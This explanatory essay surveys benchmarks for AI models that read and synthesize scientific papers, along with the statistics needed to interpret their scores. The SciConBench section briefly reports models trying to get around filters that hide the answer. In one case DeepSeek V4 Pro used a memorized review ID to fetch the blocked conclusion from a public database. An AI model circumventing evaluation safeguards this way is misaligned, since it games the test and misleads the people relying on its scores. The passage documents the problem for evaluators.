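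How much a model should look for false assumptions depends on how often questions contain them. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13 of 100 real questions that people had asked a chatbot. When they weighted the scores by that share, just asking the model to answer the question did better overall than any method designed to catch false assumptions. This trade-off may be smaller when the model is given the paper, because it can check an assumption against the text instead of relying on memory or a search. But scientists may make more mistaken assumptions about a paper they haven't read than people do in ordinary chats.

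A tester can measure both kinds of error by pairing each false-premise question with a sound one in nearly the same words. For the invented trial, one question could ask what share of completers on the double dose had relief, and the other what share of completers on the treatment did. A model should reply to the first that nobody received a double dose and answer 60% to the second. If it answers 60% to both, it is accepting whatever the question assumes. If it disputes both, it is rejecting sound questions, a habit that would raise its score on a test with only false premises.

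## Testing conclusions, criticism and synthesis

Besides looking things up in papers, scientists decide how far to trust a result, notice when a method can't support it, and work out what a group of papers has established. A tester usually can't copy the answers for these tasks from one sentence of a paper, and experts may disagree about them.

### Summaries that claim more than the paper

A summary should not make a result sound broader than it is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and 600 covered 100 full articles, mostly on clinical studies.

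They classed a conclusion as generalized if it described the results in the present tense, recommended an action, or made a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", instead of about the people in the study. They counted a summary as overgeneralizing if it had such a conclusion and the original did not.

One abstract reported that young people with type 2 diabetes who took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide once a week had better blood-sugar control over 26 weeks than those on a placebo. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The model left out the dose, the duration and the placebo, and it added a claim of safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

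Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts had one. The first prompt only asked for a summary, and the second also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
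| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely for every model in the table that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, worked better. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. This ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, so if 40% of the experts' summaries had such a conclusion, about 76% of the models' would.

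The measure counts changes in wording that may not mislead anyone. In one printed example, the abstract says that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, and the summary changes this to "is associated". For the four older models, the published number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, in all eight combinations of model and prompt. For those models at least, the percentages effectively measure tense changes, only some of which would mislead a doctor as the dulaglutide summary could.

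Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and later models have replaced all ten in the study. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026.

### Linking claims to evidence

To judge whether a conclusion goes too far, a reader has to find the evidence behind it. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on this step with CLAIM-BENCH, a set of more than 300 pairs of claims and evidence from papers on AI. In the invented pain trial, the claim that the treatment relieves more patients would be paired with the relief rates of 60% and 50% in the results table.

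Javaji and colleagues tested how well six models could identify claims in scientific papers and link them to their evidence. GPT-4 and Claude found more claim-evidence pairs than the open models did and made fewer false links. Models linked scattered evidence better when they did the work in three passes or handled items one by one, although this took more computing. Later models far outperform GPT-4, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

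A linking score shows whether a model can follow a paper's argument, but judging a claim also requires checking whether the argument holds. A model could link the trial's claim to the correct table and still not notice that 40 patients are missing from it.

### Faults that the question doesn't name

A question that mentions the pain trial's missing patients gives away what to look for. *Not Search, but Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScholScan, a benchmark whose questions leave out such hints. One example concerns calcein, a dye that marks new bone. A conventional question would be which problems arise from labelling bone with calcein over a short interval. In ScholScan, the model is asked to assess the methods section for measurement problems, and must discover for itself that a one-day interval is too short to measure how fast bone forms. Even this question is a strong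 hint, since it names the section and the type of problem.

ScholScan has 1,800 questions on 715 papers in 13 scientific fields, covering nine types of error. Some are real errors that reviewers found in papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the others by editing sentences in several places in a good paper so that, for example, a dose was 1.5 mg/kg in one figure and 15 mg/kg in another. Ten experts then discarded 1,700 of 3,500 draft questions and revised 1,541 of the 1,800 that remained.

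With extracted text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 30.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 scored 22.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 5.7. GPT-5 scored highest with page images, at 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage on text because it had created many of the errors. It did best on faults in data handling (56.6) and conclusions drawn from too narrow a sample (44.3). It did badly on calculations and formulas (10.3), which text extraction often garbles.

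Searching for relevant passages did not help, because the question doesn't describe what to search for. A version of Qwen3 scored 17.4 with the whole text and between 6.8 and 16.7 with four search methods. The best method found less than half of the relevant passages in its top five results. When Li and colleagues supplied the right evidence by hand, the score rose only to 24.5. This model's main difficulty was therefore recognizing the fault rather than finding the relevant passages.

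These scores are not the percentage of errors that a model found. A response scores zero if it misses the target error. If it finds the error, the score is

detection × √(location × reasoning) × penalty for unrelated errors

Suppose the answer key lists two places in the paper as evidence and four steps of reasoning. A model identifies the error, cites both places and two others, and matches the first three steps. Its location mark is 0.47, because the formula deducts marks for the extra places. Its reasoning mark is 0.75 squared, or 0.56. If the model also mentions two other errors, the penalty multiplies the result by 0.81, and the final score is about 0.41 out of 1, even though the model diagnosed the error correctly.

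The penalty for mentioning unrelated errors grows quickly. An otherwise perfect response keeps 90% of its marks with one such error, 44% with three and 4% with five. This deters models from listing every fault they can think of. But a rejected paper often has several real weaknesses, and the answer key lists only one. A model that found all of them, as a good reviewer should, could lose most of its marks.

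Li and colleagues' results show how hard it is for a model to find an unnamed fault and how much the scoring rule matters, but the models they tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

### Answering a reviewer's criticism

Despite its name, the "critical assessment" part of the *PaperMind* benchmark tests whether a model can answer reviewers' questions about a paper's possible weaknesses, not whether it can find those weaknesses itself. Zhao and colleagues took 294 questions about computer science papers from public peer reviews, and the model had to answer each one as the authors had. It could use tools to read the paper and search the web.

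An LLM judge rated the answers on a five-point scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.64, GPT-4o mini 2.57, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.43, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 2.42. These models are unlikely to be almost equally good at answering critics, so the test probably failed to distinguish between them. The F1 score, which measures word overlap here, gave a different order, with Claude 3 Haiku first at 0.255 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the bottom at 0.198.

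The choice of questions also favours the authors. Zhao and colleagues kept only exchanges after which the reviewer raised the paper's score, which they took as a sign that both the question and the reply were substantial. This filter removes criticisms that the authors couldn't answer, so a model that sided with the reviewer would usually disagree with the answer key. All seven models are out of date, and the paper includes no results for 2026 models.

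### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower form of the same judgement. It gave them two versions of a plan for a machine-learning experiment and asked which was methodologically sounder. One version described an experiment from a published paper. In the other, a language model had changed a detail to introduce a flaw. The median plan was about 1,050 words long, and the change affected 2% of the text. In a similar pair of plans for the invented trial, one might count every patient who left as unrelieved, while the other analysed only those who finished.

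Each of the 1,858 pairs appears twice, once with the sound plan first and once with it second. A model gets credit only if it chooses the sound plan both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the declined pairs count as errors.

Some models changed their answers when the order of the two plans was reversed. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model chose correctly in only one order, it was often because the sound plan came first. In explaining its correct choice, the model usually identified the planted flaw, so it had recognized the flaw in one order and accepted it in the other. One model called it a red flag that a plan left failures out of a success rate, but praised the same choice when the order was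 reversed. Models also tended to prefer a flawed plan if it was more specific, disclosed its weakness or followed common practice.

Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid, based on a sample checked by graduate students and researchers with doctorates. If a perfect judge's answer differed from the key on every invalid pair, it would score only 86%, so faults in the test could account for up to 14 of the 22 points that Opus 5 lost. The team had also removed pairs that several models solved easily, and adversarial filtering of this kind tends to raise the share of faulty items. On the other hand, the test is easier than reviewing a paper, because the two plans differ in one place and the model knows that one of them is worse. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and a third is on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic makes the two highest-scoring models.

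### A hundred papers on one weather pattern

A scientist who reviews a literature has to find the papers, judge how much each one matters and say what they show together. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, released in November 2026, tests each step against an existing review written by people. That review covers the Spanish plume, a layer of warm, dry air that can lead to severe storms in western Europe. The human reviewers searched for every article containing the phrase and found 102, of which 18 discussed the plume in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing.

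Five AI tools first searched for the articles on their own. The best found 42, and all five together found 57. Limited access to journals was a large part of the problem. After the researchers logged in through a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

Three tools then received all 102 articles and built a database with one row per article.

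| Tool | Substantial articles identified (of 18) | Passing mentions wrongly called substantial (of 84) | All articles classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 18 | 66 (79%) | 35% |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 18 | 65 (77%) | 36% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 18 | 34 (40%) | 67% |

The perfect result on the 18 substantial articles is weak evidence of comprehension, because a tool that called every article substantial would match it. A tool that called every article a passing mention would classify 82% of all the articles correctly, more than any of the three tools did. The tools mostly quoted the articles accurately but misjudged how much the phrase mattered to some of them. All the quotations in the databases from Codex and Claude Code were word for word, as were 94 of NotebookLM's 101.

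Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including where the air comes from and what researchers disagree about. Two experts, who did not know which tool had written which text, rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria. One had led the human review, and the other had taken no part in it. The table gives their average ratings for accuracy, for insight and for all five criteria.

| Tool | Review's lead author: accuracy | Insight | All criteria | Independent expert: accuracy | Insight | All criteria |
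|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.68 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.34 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.92 |

The two experts agreed that the texts were more accurate than insightful. But one ranked Codex as the best tool and the other ranked it last, a disagreement that a study with only one expert would have missed. They gave the same rating only 24% of the time and came within one point of each other 67% of the time.

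The experts also found errors that a check of quotations would miss. One tool described the plume as warm, moist air, repeating a mistake in several of the articles. The original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. All three tools also overstated how much researchers agree. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade claims of consensus without evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the same kind of fault in tools more than a year older, which they tested on single papers.

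The prompt may explain some of the low marks for insight, because it had many rules against unsupported statements and none that encouraged interpretation. The researchers also tested only one topic and ran each tool once, in July and August 2026. All three companies have since released newer models.

### Experts on superconductors and other tests across papers

Physicists still disagree about why cuprates, a family of copper-based materials, conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, so a good answer to a question about these materials has to describe several competing views. For *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), experts wrote 67 such questions and graded the answers of six AI systems. The rubric covered balance between views, factual completeness, brevity, supporting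 evidence and the relevance of any images.

Systems that searched a collection of 1,726 papers chosen by experts did better than commercial models without access to it, especially on completeness and how well their answers were supported. This fits the weather study, where access to the right papers made a large difference. Part of the advantage came from the experts, who had already found the relevant literature. Journal articles take months to appear, so the commercial models tested are older than the publication date suggests, and the ranking may not hold for current models.

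Xiong, Yuan and colleagues (2026) automated more of the process in *PaperScope*. They linked over 2,000 AI papers in a network of related findings, selected groups of papers on a common theme and wrote more than 2,000 questions whose answers require text, tables and figures from several papers. OpenAI Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, which search and write reports on their own, scored poorly. Both systems predate the study, so the result may not apply to newer ones.

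The makers of two other tests keep testing new models on them. AstaBench, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has more than 2,400 problems covering literature, code, data analysis and whole research projects. According to Ai2's *AstaBench update* (April 30, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 58.0%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.9%. The best system in August 2025 scored about 53%. Most of the gains were in coding and complete projects. Gains in understanding the literature were only moderate, and GPT-5.5 narrowly led in that category. The 58.0% therefore reflects more than reading ability, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.7.

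### SciConBench

The second live test, from *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), uses questions made from more than 9,000 systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international network of researchers. In each review, experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and write a conclusion. The model can search the web and must write its own one-paragraph conclusion, which software scores by comparing it with the review's.

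The harness blocks the published review, which contains the answer. It removes pages from Cochrane's websites, search results that mention Cochrane or the review's title, and anything published after the review. In a check of 150 search results and pages, these filters caught about 97% of what they should have and removed every copy of a target review. Models still try to get around the filters. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a review's identification number, memorized in training, to fetch the text from a public database, a route that Jung and colleagues then closed.

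SciConBench adds newly published reviews every month to limit contamination. According to its dashboard, it then tests the latest model from each of seven companies, along with three older models for comparison.

For scoring, software breaks both conclusions into single statements. An LLM judge checks how many of the model's statements the review supports or contradicts, and how many of the review's statements the model covers. If a model makes 20 statements, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 2, its precision is the share supported (10/20) multiplied by the share not contradicted (18/20), or 0.45. If it covers 6 of the review's 10 statements, its completeness is 0.60. The F1 score is then 0.51.

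No model has done that well under the blocking rules. At launch, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 score, 0.337. The latest published scores are from the September 2026 release, which covers 185 reviews.

| Model | F1 | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.481 | 0.264 |
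| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.300 |

The current best score is therefore 0.411. It comes from a different set of reviews than the 0.337, so the difference between the two isn't an exact measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviews' content than any other model but had the lowest precision, because it also made many statements that the reviews didn't support.

An unsupported statement may still be true. At the launch, GPT-5.1 made about 53 statements per conclusion, compared with about 10 in the reviews' own conclusions. The prompt told models to describe the strengths and limits of the evidence and to suggest further research, which produces statements that the review may not contain. A true statement from a relevant study would lower the score just as an invented one would.

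The share of conclusions with at least one contradiction, between 45% and 84% at the launch, could also be inflated by judging errors. If the judge wrongly flagged a contradiction in just 2% of statements, 64% of conclusions with 50 statements would have at least one. But Jung and colleagues also found real errors. Some models reversed the effect of a treatment, and others drew overly broad conclusions without saying which outcomes had improved. In 18 of 20 cases they examined closely, the model combined the evidence incorrectly, for example by treating "very uncertain" findings as solid. Source selection or search went wrong in only six.

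Searching under the blocking rules hardly helped the launch models. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 with search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 and 0.297. So much of what the test measured was general medical knowledge. Search may have helped little because the harness covers only open web pages and freely available papers, whereas Cochrane reviewers can also read subscription journals. The weather study suggests that this difference in access matters a great deal, but nobody has run SciConBench with library access.

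Without the blocking rules, o3-deep-research's score rose from 0.337 to 0.508. OpenEvidence, a commercial service for doctors, scored 0.522 with access to the published reviews. Neither 0.508 nor 0.522 measures synthesis alone, because either system could have copied a conclusion it found.

### What to grade against

Each of these tests needs a standard for a good answer, but an implication question may have several good answers. Suppose a published review of the invented trial concluded that the treatment probably relieves slightly more patients, that the certainty is low, and that it is low because of the number of patients who left. A model answers that the trial doesn't settle the question because the gap could be due to chance. Under SciConBench's method, this answer might cover one of the three statements, the low certainty, and get a completeness of 0.33, although an expert could reasonably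 prefer it to the published conclusion.

Published conclusions are still useful as a standard because experts have already written thousands of them with great care, and a judge can apply them to every new model at low cost. To estimate the highest score a system could reach, Jung and colleagues submitted 100 of the reviews' own conclusions as answers, which earned 0.95. This shows that the scoring software loses little information, but a model's 0.411 should be compared with what a second team of experts would score if they reviewed the same studies independently. Nobody has measured that score, partly because a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

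A panel of experts can accept a good answer that nobody expected, but it is slow and its members disagree. The two weather experts ranked the tools differently. Even on the narrower question of whether a review supports a single statement, two doctors in Jung and colleagues' study agreed only 69% of the time, and each statement took them about six minutes. They agreed 83% of the time on whether the model had covered a given point. The LLM judge agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other, so it can replace one of them, but it can't settle the cases where they disagree.

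A rubric is a compromise between the two. Guo and colleagues' rubric has a mark for balance, which a system can earn by setting out the rival theories without having to choose the one a particular grader favours. But experts must decide in advance what deserves credit, and they can overlook a good argument.

Planting an error in a paper to test fault-finding gives testers one known flaw, but the paper may contain others. An expert should check any other errors a model reports before the model loses points for them. Real errors could be added to the answer key so that later models get credit for finding them.

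The same procedure would work for conclusions. Testers could start with the published conclusion and have at least two experts separately read the model answers that disagree with it. Without knowing which model wrote each answer, the experts would judge from the underlying studies whether it is defensible. Answers that all the experts accept would be added to the answer key, and answers they disagree on would not be scored. This takes more work than comparing text with a single reference, but only the disputed answers would need it.

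## Reading the score: sample size, repeated runs and human comparison

Even a test with sound questions, properly supplied papers and fair marking shows only how a model did on the questions asked. A scientist who wants to use the model also needs to know how often it will be right on other questions, whether it will give the same answer if asked again, and whether a person would have done better.

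### What 23 questions can show

Imran and Solanky wrote that ResearchQA's false-premise and unanswerable questions split the eight models "cleanly". But the refusal scores seem to rest on only 23 such questions, and a different set of 23 would have given somewhat different results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong, the typical size of the error in that estimate, called the standard error, is

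√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For 20 correct answers out of 23, this gives 73% to 101%, which is impossible. The formula works badly for small sets of questions and for scores near the top.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true success rate under which the observed score would be unsurprising:

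(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Model | Correct out of 23 | Refusal score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0.870 | 68% to 95% |
| GPT-5.4, GLM-4.7 | 18 | 0.783 | 58% to 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 0.739 | 54% to 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 0.652 | 45% to 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 0.478 | 29% to 67% |

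Only the top and bottom models' intervals don't overlap, and the gap between them is small. Overlap is a rough guide, though, because all the models answered the same questions. A better way to compare two models is to look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to have got each of these questions right.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got five more questions right than Gemini 3 Flash. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if 3.1 Pro was right and Flash wrong on exactly five questions, and they matched on all the others. Even then, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16 (2 × ½⁵), more often than the usual significance threshold of one in 20 allows. Five is the widest gap among the top seven models, so none of the differences among them is statistically significant.

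The last-placed model, gpt-oss-120b, got nine fewer questions right than the two leaders. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on which questions each missed. Taken alone, that is fairly good evidence that gpt-oss-120b is worse, but eight models form 28 pairs, and the widest of 28 gaps can be large by chance. A strict correction for this multiplies even the lowest figure, 0.4%, by 28, which gives about 11%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes how to analyse all the models together instead of pair by pair, and *evalci* (2026) is a free software library for calculating intervals for benchmark results.

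Testing more questions would resolve most of this uncertainty. Imran and Solanky tested 100 of their 6,211 questions. If the full set has the same share of false-premise and unanswerable questions, it contains about 1,400 of them, and testing them all would shrink the interval around a score of 87% to about two points on either side. A larger sample would still not show whether the refusal score measures the right thing.

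### Questions about the same paper

These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same paper often aren't. If the software garbles a paper's main table, the model may miss every question that depends on it. If the model knows the subject well, it may answer every question on the paper correctly. Ten questions on one paper can therefore provide little more evidence than two or three.

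Miller measured the effect of grouping questions by passage on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for the grouping raised it to 1.34, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. For RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%.

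A common approximation shows how the loss depends on the grouping. When each paper has m questions, the effective number of questions is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same paper. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Suppose r is 0.25. Then 200 questions spread over 20 papers are worth about 62 unrelated ones, while 200 questions spread over 100 papers are worth 160. Testers who can afford only 200 questions should therefore use more papers and ask less about each.

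Grouping of questions by paper probably matters little for the ResearchQA sample, because Imran and Solanky took questions at even intervals from a set with about 13 per paper. It matters more for RPC-Bench, which has 2,787 questions on 200 papers, about 14 per paper. A report should give the numbers of both questions and papers.

### Average accuracy and dependability

If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, a scientist who asks it 20 questions while reading a paper has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 correct answers. For a 95% chance, the model would need to answer about 99.7% of questions correctly.

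The errors may not be independent. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on 90% of papers and gets half the questions wrong on the other 10%. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but the chance of 20 correct answers about one paper is now about 90%. On the remaining papers, about ten of the 20 answers would be wrong. Errors clustered like this may be more dangerous, since a reader who got correct answers about the first nine papers may have stopped checking by the tenth.

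Benchmarks of the usual size can't confirm very high reliability. If a model makes no errors on n questions, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that it is right 99.7% of the time would take roughly 1,000 questions without a mistake. The answer keys would also have to be nearly perfect.

An average score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. One model might always fail the same 5% of questions, while another might fail any question one time in 20. Both score 95%, but if testers ask every question four times, the first model gets 95% of them right all four times and the second only 81%. Asking a question several times and taking the majority answer would help a user of the second model but not of the first.

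*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) directly tests how consistently models answer. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. A stricter measure gives credit for a group only if the model answers all four variants correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On that measure, the five averaged 85.8%.

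If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only about 61% of the groups (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure was much higher, so the errors were concentrated in a few groups. The same models reached 100% when they needed to succeed only once in repeated tries, so they could do the tasks but didn't do them every time.

None of these questions involves reading a research paper, and Kelly and colleagues built them from seed questions that at least one of five selected models had failed. The 85.8% therefore can't be applied to questions about papers. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is a reason to test consistency on charts and figures.

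### Repeated runs on questions about papers

There is less published evidence on questions about papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports three runs of PaperQA2, a program that searches the literature and answers questions from what it finds, on the 248 questions of LitQA2. PaperQA2's accuracy was 66.0%, with a standard deviation across runs of 1.2 points, or about three questions.

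The program could have changed some of its answers between runs despite that small spread. If 20 answers had changed from right to wrong and 20 others from wrong to right, the average would have stayed the same. The score's full uncertainty is also larger than 1.2 points, because with 248 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about three points.

Skarlinski and colleagues set the temperature to 0, the least random setting, and found that the results still varied. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can change a model's average score and replace occasional errors with permanent ones. Testers who lower it also miss inconsistency that users will see, since users of chat applications usually can't change the setting.

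Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. In his worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error). Even unlimited repeats would remove only two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

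The closest thing to a rewording test on research material is Tampered ML, which showed models the same two experiment plans in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 66% of single comparisons and in both orders 43% of the time, close to the 44% expected if its errors were independent (0.66 × 0.66). A correct choice in one order therefore barely predicted a correct choice in the other. No published test of questions about papers appears to score both repeats and rewordings. Testers could do this with little extra work by writing a second version of each question, asking each version four times and reporting the share of questions that the model got right all eight times.

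### What a human score depends on

Readers often judge a model's score of 80% by what a person would get, but people's scores depend on test conditions at least as much as models' scores do.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested. The researchers then had 153 people answer 960 such questions. Their accuracy was 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than the people in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

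On V\*, a set of questions about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but people in Kang and colleagues' best condition scored 60.6% on a sample of these questions. Participants couldn't zoom in, which may explain the difference. A biologist reading a survival curve on a printout is at a similar disadvantage compared with a model that can crop the image.

For a human comparison on a test about research papers, the main conditions are who reads, for how long, with what tools and for what pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers much of this. It asks testers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any differences from the model's test, or to explain why there is no human score. Wei and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 113 human baselines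 in *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* and found shortcomings in the methods.

The human readers should be people who might ask a model about the paper, such as scientists in the field who have not read it, rather than its authors, who know too much, or crowd workers, who know too little. They need the same files as the model, including the supplement, and should also be allowed to answer that the paper does not say. Graders should mark human and model answers together without knowing which is which. Testers should set a time limit and record how long people take, since a model may match a scientist who reads the paper for ten minutes but not one who reads it for two hours. Several people should answer each question, so that a hard question can be told apart from a weak reader.

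ELAIPBench's human score, which came from the same checkers whose mistakes decided which questions counted as hard, shows what happens without such a design.

### PaperQA2 against biologists in 2024

Skarlinski and colleagues' study was one of the first careful comparisons between people and a machine, PaperQA2, on questions about the literature. Each LitQA2 question is multiple-choice, and its answer is in the main text of a recent biology paper but not in the abstract. Neither the people nor the machine received the paper, so both had to find it. They could also choose "insufficient information", which was the right answer to a few of the questions.

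The nine people had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had up to a week for each set of questions and could use the web and their institutions' journal subscriptions. The researchers asked them not to use AI tools but couldn't enforce this. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on their performance.

| | Accuracy (correct out of all questions) | Precision (correct out of questions answered) |
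|---|---|---|
| Nine biologists | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| PaperQA2 | 66.0% | 85.2% |

PaperQA2 was about as accurate as the biologists and more precise, because it declined to answer 21.9% of the questions. Skarlinski and colleagues called its precision superhuman. But the biologists earned a bonus for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so they did better to guess when unsure. PaperQA2, by contrast, was instructed to say it couldn't answer when the evidence was insufficient. The gap in precision therefore partly reflects different incentives, and a fairer test would have charged the biologists for wrong answers.

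The human figures are also uncertain. The nine people's accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points. Together they gave 266 answers to 248 questions, so almost every question was answered by only one person.

Contamination can distort human scores as well as model scores. In a third round, some people scored above 90% on sets where the average had been 66.3%. Websites had copied the questions from GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so a Google search returned the answers. The researchers excluded the affected results.

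### LitQA2 since 2024

Later systems have passed the 2024 scores. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a life-science literature search tool, tested GPT-5.4 on a version of LitQA2 without answer options. GPT-5.4 got 17.6% right from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with the new tool. The last score is 11 points above the biologists' accuracy, even though the biologists had answer options. The 2024 answer leak is a reason for caution about the web-search score. It is less of a concern for the new tool's score, because the tool was used in place of general web search.

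*AstaBench* (2025) uses 75 test questions from LitQA2, all based on papers available in full text. *SAIL* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from 82.05% to 95.24% for 15 open-weight models on AstaBench's full-text question-answering task. Several of these scores are impossible on 75 questions. The lowest, 82.05% for Ring-2.6-1T, matches 32 correct answers out of 39 and no other total up to 75. The scores are therefore probably precision, the share correct among the questions a model answered. If so, they should be compared with the biologists' precision of 73.8%, which 14 of the 15 models beat by more than ten points. But Ring-2.6-1T may have answered only 39 of the 75 questions, in which case its accuracy across all 75 would be 43%.

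The human baseline has hardly changed. *MuninAI* (2026), an October paper on a research assistant that laboratories can run themselves, still cites the 2024 baseline of nine people as its human reference. Laurent and colleagues have since switched to LitQA3.

People still clearly outperform AI at the broader task of writing literature reviews. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), AI text won only 208 of 904 decisive comparisons (23%) against human-written reviews on overall usefulness. Claims that AI has overtaken scientists at "reading the literature" should therefore specify the task.

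### What a report should state

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a long checklist for AI tests, with items such as the source of the questions, the definition of a correct answer and checks for contamination. A shorter list is enough to judge most claims about how well a model reads papers. Suppose a company announces that its model answers 92% of questions about research papers correctly and beats scientists. The right-hand column gives details that a full report might contain.

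| What to state | The invented result |
|---|---|
| Questions and papers | 200 questions on 20 papers, all newer than the model's training data |
| What the model received | The whole PDF and the supplement, with no web access |
| Who marked the answers | Two experts, who did not know which answers came from the model |
| Score and interval | 184 correct (92%), with an interval of 83% to 97% after allowing for ten questions per paper |
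| Score by type of question | Stated-fact 118 of 120, integration 44 of 50, implication 22 of 30 |
| Score without the paper | 41% |
| Consistency | Right on all eight tries (two wordings, four runs each) for 80% of the questions |
| Human comparison | 20 doctoral students in the field, one per paper, with 45 minutes, the same files and no AI tools, paid a bonus for right answers and charged for wrong ones: 176 correct (88%) |

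The interval assumes a correlation of 0.25 between results on the same paper. Without that allowance, it would run from 87% to 95%.

The results don't support the claim that the model beats scientists. Suppose the model was right and the student wrong on 18 questions, and the reverse on 10. Two equally good readers would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five, even before accounting for the grouping of questions by paper. With only one student per paper, there is also no way to tell whether a low human score came from a difficult paper or a weak reader.

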